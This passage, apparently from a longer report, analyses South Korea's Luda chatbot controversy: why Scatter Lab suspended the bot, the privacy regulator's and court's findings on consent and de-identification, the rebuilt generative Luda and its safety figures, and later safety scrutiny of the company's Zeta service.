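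The timing seems to favour Oh. Scatter Lab had kept Luda running through more than a week of sexual harassment and two days of criticism over the hostile remarks, then suspended it on the day the Privacy Commission announced it had begun fact-finding. But the complaints about hate speech and privacy arose within about a day of each other, over a weekend, and a small company might well have waited until Monday to act on either. Scatter Lab did not suspend Luda on Sunday, despite the privacy complaints. The regulator had not ordered anything by Monday afternoon, when the company was already considering suspension, and it opened its formal investigation only after the company announced the suspension.

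Legal risk is a better argument for privacy, because lawyers reviewing the statement on 11 January would have had more reason to worry about Scatter Lab's use of messages than about Luda's insults. The Privacy Commission could penalise the company for its handling of data, and customers were preparing to sue. Chea noted on 14 January that no investigation of Luda's remarks had been reported. Civic groups did take the remarks to the National Human Rights Commission, but only in February (*Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*).

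On the other hand, the two best-known calls for suspension, from Lee Jae-woong and the ethics association, were entirely or largely about discrimination. The company centred its announcement on an apology to minorities and promised to bring the service back once it had fixed Luda's weaknesses. A firm that expected to lose its data would probably not have promised this so readily.

On 15 January, four days later, Scatter Lab said it would discard the response database and the model once the investigation ended. It still denied any risk of a leak and said it was acting because users were anxious. It would build a new database and model from scratch, and had not decided whether to keep the character. Privacy concerns best explain the decision to discard the data, because the engineers could have worked on the hostile replies without destroying the whole database. Both complaints probably contributed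 to Monday's suspension, but no account from inside the company shows how much each one mattered. The complaint about private messages then led the company to end that version of Luda, which it had suspended only temporarily.

### Luda as an immature child

In the suspension statement, Kim also compared Luda to an "immature child" who had only just begun to talk with people. The translation is by Oh, who quotes another interview in which Kim said that Luda was a young child with no experience of learning which behaviour is disrespectful in which context. Older people apply the Korean word he used for "disrespectful" almost exclusively to the young.

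Oh objects that developers often use the comparison to a child as an excuse, because it makes a failure look like an initial technical mistake. It also spreads the blame for Luda's behavior to everyone who helped make the chatbot or talked to it, since everyone around a child has some part in its upbringing.

There is still a good case for comparing Luda to a child. A three-year-old who repeats a swear word does not hold the opinion it expresses. Luda likewise did not hold the opinions in its replies or understand whom they would hurt. The comparison also fits the repair that Kim had proposed. Adults teach a child that a remark that is acceptable about the soup is unacceptable about a guest, and labellers would have taught the scoring model much the same distinction.

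The comparison doesn't have to excuse the developers either. When a small child insults a guest, the guest holds the parents responsible. Oh herself quotes a line by Collins, a writer on artificial intelligence, that "someone is mothering and fathering" such machines. On that reading, Scatter Lab was the parent, and it was stricter than any real parent could be because it had selected every sentence Luda could use.

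Kim, however, was asking for patience, which people give children because children learn from being corrected. Luda did not learn from its users, so they were not helping to raise it, and Oh is right that they should not share the blame for how it behaved. Parents also keep a child who insults people away from strangers for a while, but Scatter Lab had presented Luda as a 20-year-old student to hundreds of thousands of strangers.

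## Which of the January claims and promises held up

In January 2021, Scatter Lab told its customers that they had agreed to its use of their chats and that it had removed identifying details. It also promised to bring back a better Luda. The Privacy Commission ruled on the first two claims in April.

### Consent

On 28 April 2021, about 100 days after its investigation began, the Privacy Commission found that Scatter Lab had broken the Personal Information Protection Act in eight ways. It imposed a penalty of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won, totaling 103.3 million won (about $92,900). That was roughly 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 or so users whose chats Scatter Lab had taken. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, this was the first time the commission had sanctioned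 an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information.

Scatter Lab's defence depended on its privacy policy, which listed "new service development" among the uses of customers' data. Two days after the suspension, the company still held that its way of obtaining consent raised "no legal issue", as Seolginna Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. The commission disagreed and held, in Jo's summary, that people who had simply logged in to Science of Love or Text At had not consented to the use of their chats in something like Luda, because they could not have expected it from the phrase "new service development". Scatter Lab had therefore used the chats beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

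This still lets a company reuse data in some cases. Scatter Lab could have told customers that it wanted to use their chats for a chatbot that would talk to strangers, and asked for separate consent, though many would have refused. Jo also reports that experts disagreed about the case, and that the commission consulted industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups before deciding. So the company's reading of its own policy was at least arguable in January, though a good lawyer might have warned against relying on it.

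Several of the other violations did not depend on how anyone interpreted that phrase. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent. It had also kept the data of members who had left, and had neither deleted nor separately stored the data of users inactive for more than a year. The company's January apologies, as the press reported them, did not mention these violations.

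None of the violations in Jo's summary specifically concerns the other person in each chat. People had complained in January that this person had no say.

### De-identification

Scatter Lab's assurances about identifying details are harder to judge because the company held several datasets and did not always make clear which one it meant.

On 10 January Scatter Lab said that it had de-identified all the training data, but the commission found that the company had trained Luda's model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the chats.

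The next day's more detailed assurance, about deleting names, numbers and English text, may have concerned only the response database. Kim's later account fits this reading. When Chea asked him in August 2021 whether the old Luda had repeated exactly what was in the database, he replied that the company had removed "all the letters and numbers" from it. He must have meant Latin letters, since Luda's sentences were in Korean. Scatter Lab may well have cleaned the smaller set, from which Luda took its replies, but not the larger one. Jo's list of violations does not include Luda giving out personal details in its chats.

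This distinction matters a good deal to an engineer. Luda could send only stored sentences, so a phone number that appeared only in the training data could not turn up in a reply. A customer would probably have cared less. If a company tells her it has de-identified her chats, she will assume it no longer feeds her address and her boyfriend's phone number into its software.

Scatter Lab also made a third set of sentences public. From October 2019 to January 2021, it shared AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub and posted 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences with them. In these sentences, the commission found 22 first names and 34 references to places, down to the neighbourhood, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. Scatter Lab had admitted part of this on 13 January. Cho reports that the company counted 100 chat sessions and about 1,700 sentences in the file, which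 staff had extracted for internal tests. An automatic process for removing real names had missed some. The company apologised and made the page private.

The commission treated the file as pseudonymised data, meaning data in which a company has removed or replaced identifying details so that nobody can be identified without further information. South Korean law forbids anyone sharing such data from including information that can identify a specific individual, and the commission ruled that Scatter Lab had broken this rule. A first name alone identifies almost nobody, but a session ran to about 14 sentences, and a reader who knew a Minji in a certain neighbourhood, with a boyfriend and a particular way of complaining about him, might well have recognised her.

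The company's statement on 11 January that no identifying information had leaked was wrong, unless it referred only to Luda's replies. The GitHub file had been public for more than a year by then.

The file also gives a rough idea of how well automatic filtering worked. It still contained one name for every 65 sentences. At that rate, a database of 100 million sentences would hold about 1.5 million names. Luda's response database probably held far fewer, because the engineers had cleaned it in other ways and may have used a stricter filter. But even a hundredth of that rate would leave about 15,000 names for Luda to send, so it is unsurprising that the company admitted in January that its filtering had missed some.

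### The disputed screenshots

Kim also made a new claim in the August interview. He told Chea that 19 of the roughly 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics", and that the company had been unable to explain this clearly in January because one misunderstanding had followed another.

Kim was almost certainly talking about screenshots that seemed to show personal information. He mentioned them while answering a question about privacy, and 20 screenshots would be far too few to cover the hostile remarks that users had posted. Scatter Lab had also apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks, which it would be very unlikely to do if it thought users had forged them.

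"Mosaic" is the usual Korean word for pixelation, so Kim probably meant that someone had blurred part of the image, which is quite different from manipulation. A considerate person who found a stranger's address in a chat and wanted to warn others would blur the address before posting it. The blurring stops readers from checking the claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Kim did not say how many of the 19 were fakes and how many were only blurred, so the number of fakes could be anywhere from none to 19.

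Neither the commission's reported findings nor the later court ruling confirms his count, and no independent check of the screenshots seems to have appeared. Scatter Lab could easily have checked them in January 2021 by searching the response database for each disputed sentence. The company said it had erased that database by August. Even by Kim's own figures, one screenshot was neither altered nor blurred.

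### The customers' lawsuit

On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the Science of Love customers who had begun a group action in January 2021, and ordered Scatter Lab to pay them up to 400,000 won each (about $290). According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent, and rejected its defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was "scientific research".

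Scatter Lab needed both defences to succeed, because South Korean law lets an organisation process pseudonymised data for scientific research without asking the people concerned. The commission's finding about names and phone numbers in the training data had already weakened the claim that the data was pseudonymised. The research defence had some basis, since the law counts privately funded research and the development of technology as scientific research. But Scatter Lab also put sentences from the chats into a product and sent them to hundreds of thousands of people, which is hard to describe as research even under that broad definition.

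The 400,000 won for each successful plaintiff is over 2,000 times the commission's penalty per user, but the total is modest because the award covers only the plaintiffs. If about 300 people took part, as Kang reported at the start, Scatter Lab would owe at most around 120 million won, not much more than it had to pay in 2021. The same award to all 600,000 users would total 240 billion won.

Scatter Lab appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A regulator and a court have both rejected the January claim about consent, though a higher court could still accept one of the company's defences.

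### Rebuilding Luda

Kim expected the first improvements to Luda within the first quarter of 2021. Scatter Lab publicly released its successor on 27 October 2022, about 19 months after that quarter ended. The delay is partly to the company's credit, because it replaced both the data and the method.

On 13 January 2021 the company was still offering to delete data only for people who asked. Two days later it promised to discard the response database and the model. By August it had told Chea that it had erased all the databases and conversations collected in developing Luda, though the only source for this is the company itself.

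Scatter Lab kept private chats as a source. Kim said it had changed the terms of Science of Love and was asking users again for consent to collect and use their conversations as data. He said it now de-identified the chats more strictly than the government suggested, with regular evaluations by outside experts. The renewed request for consent answers the commission's objection about unclear consent, but it does little for the other person in the chat, since a woman can accept the new terms whether or not her boyfriend agrees.

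Kim also promised that Luda would use only "completely new sentences". In August 2021, he said the chatbot would take a hint from a stored sentence and change the content, so that "I'm still doing this" might become "I'm working hard". He said this was necessary because even strict filtering of the data would not be enough if users could not accept seeing their own words in a chatbot's replies.

By the relaunch, Scatter Lab had gone further and built a generative model, Luda Gen1, which wrote each reply as the conversation went along. Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports the company's claim that this fundamentally prevented Luda from using sentences written by humans. The claim is too strong, because any fluent chatbot will sometimes write a common sentence such as "What did you have for lunch?", and generative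 models can memorise rarer passages from their training data. But the new Luda no longer depended on a store of real women's messages, which had been the most disturbing thing about the old one.

The change also made the training data riskier, because a generative model might reproduce an unmasked phone number from it. Scatter Lab therefore had a stronger reason than in 2020 to clean the whole training set, and Lee reports that the company pseudonymised the personal information in it before the relaunch.

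Generating replies was less obviously a remedy for hateful ones, because the engineers could no longer stop a reply by deleting a sentence from the store. Kim relied instead on better labelling, which he had promised in January and now described in more detail. Scatter Lab wrote a guideline based on government guidance, research on AI ethics and what it took to be social consensus, and three people judged whether each piece of data was discriminatory.

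Kim admitted that discrimination was subjective and that even scholars had no clear answer. He hoped that having three people check the data would make the process more objective, and he also planned to consult experts and run public tests. Three reviewers are better than one at catching careless mistakes. If each independently misses one bad item in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But reviewers of similar age and background tend to miss the same things, and a remark about disabled people that sounds normal to one may sound normal to all three.

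### The ethics checklist

Scatter Lab published ethics guidelines in early 2022 and replaced them in August with an *AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist*. It wrote the checklist with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research body, and with academics, lawyers and civic groups. The checklist follows the ten requirements of South Korea's national AI ethics guidelines, which include privacy, respect for diversity, accountability and safety. It also covers the company's mistakes with the first Luda.

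Oh, who translated and analysed the checklist, is critical of it. The checklist opens with messages from users who missed Luda and presents the chatbot as a precious friend, but then treats the problems as matters of engineering. On sexual harassment she found one sentence, in which Scatter Lab said that it had "seriously considered" the issues and was still thinking about them. She argues that the company improved its handling of data and its training without reconsidering why it had made Luda a young woman.

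Oh is right about the persona, since Scatter Lab brought Luda back in 2022 as a female student in her twenties. But Oh's complaint about harassment applies better to the checklist than to the product, and she acknowledges that her study does not fully cover later versions. According to Seungjin Lee, Luda 2.0 came with an abuse-detection model and a system of penalties for users, both based on the checklist. The penalties at least put the burden on the harasser, although no published figures show how often Scatter Lab imposed them or whether they worked.

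### How safe the new Luda was

Scatter Lab published one measurement of safety. It tested Luda 2.0 from 4 to 23 October 2022 and judged 99.56% of a random sample of its replies safe, against a target of 99%. This was the company's own test, and Lee's report does not give the sample size or define "safe".

A random sample is better evidence than the screenshots of 2021, but the figure still means that about one reply in 227 was unsafe. Scatter Lab also reported that the share of users who had more than 300 exchanges with Luda on their first day was 67% higher than with the previous model. If unsafe replies were spread evenly, a user who received 300 replies would have about a 73% chance of seeing at least one.

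The chatbot's mistakes were probably not spread evenly. Most chat is about lunch, work and the weather, where a reply is unlikely to go wrong. If one message in a thousand asked about a minority, a chatbot that insulted the minority every time would still score 99.9%, provided it made no other mistakes. A very good average could therefore conceal the faults that brought down the first Luda. A separate score for questions about lesbians, disabled people and Black people would have been more useful, and closer to the test that Lee Jae-woong had demanded in January 2021.

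The figure also does not show how much safer Luda had become, because Scatter Lab published no comparable rate for the 2020 version. The absence of another scandal on the same scale is some evidence of improvement. The company's other results from October 2022 measured chatbot use. Weekly conversation per user rose by about 40% compared with the previous model, and users sent over 63% more photos.

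### Kim's record on safety with Zeta

Scatter Lab's main product is now Zeta, a service on which people create fictional characters and act out stories with them. It averaged 1.29 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, more than any other South Korean service of its kind. The Korea Herald's *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* reported in 2025 that, by the company's count, 87% of users were in their teens or twenties and 65% were female. Zeta accepts users from the age of 14. A reporter who tried it for The Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* in April 2025 found rampant profanity and thought the safeguards were still insufficient, despite the lesson of Luda. Kim replied that the company would do its best to protect users by following ethical principles and adding safeguards. A parliamentary committee summoned him that autumn over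 sexual and violent content that teenagers might see on Zeta, but the hearing broke down before anyone could question him.

In October 2026 two committees summoned Kim to answer questions in public at their annual audits. He attended neither, citing overseas trips, and ZDNet Korea reported that the second hearing clashed with a forum in Japan. On 12 October, the day of the first hearing, Scatter Lab announced that by the end of the year it would limit teenagers by default to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month. The time limit still allows 21 hours a week. ZDNet Korea noted that a competitor, Wrtn, had announced the same limits a month earlier. Zeta already restricted its more permissive mode to verified adults, displayed a constant notice that the other party was an AI, and referred users who repeatedly mentioned suicide or self-harm to counselling services. These precautions are more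 serious than those Luda had in 2020.

On 7 November Scatter Lab announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. Existing users kept access, and others could use the website. The company gave no reason but said it was in talks with Apple. Apple had just tightened its rules on AI-generated sexual images and announced a minimum age rating of 18 for apps that offer romantic or sexual chats with AI companions. ZDNet Korea thought the new policies had probably played some part, but other South Korean character-chat apps remained in the store. There seems to have been no report of Zeta's return by early December. Edaily reported that on 17 November Scatter Lab set up a safety team, led by Kim himself, to cover policy, technology and operations. The team's leader can therefore hold back a launch, but he is also one of the two chief executives responsible for Zeta's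 growth.
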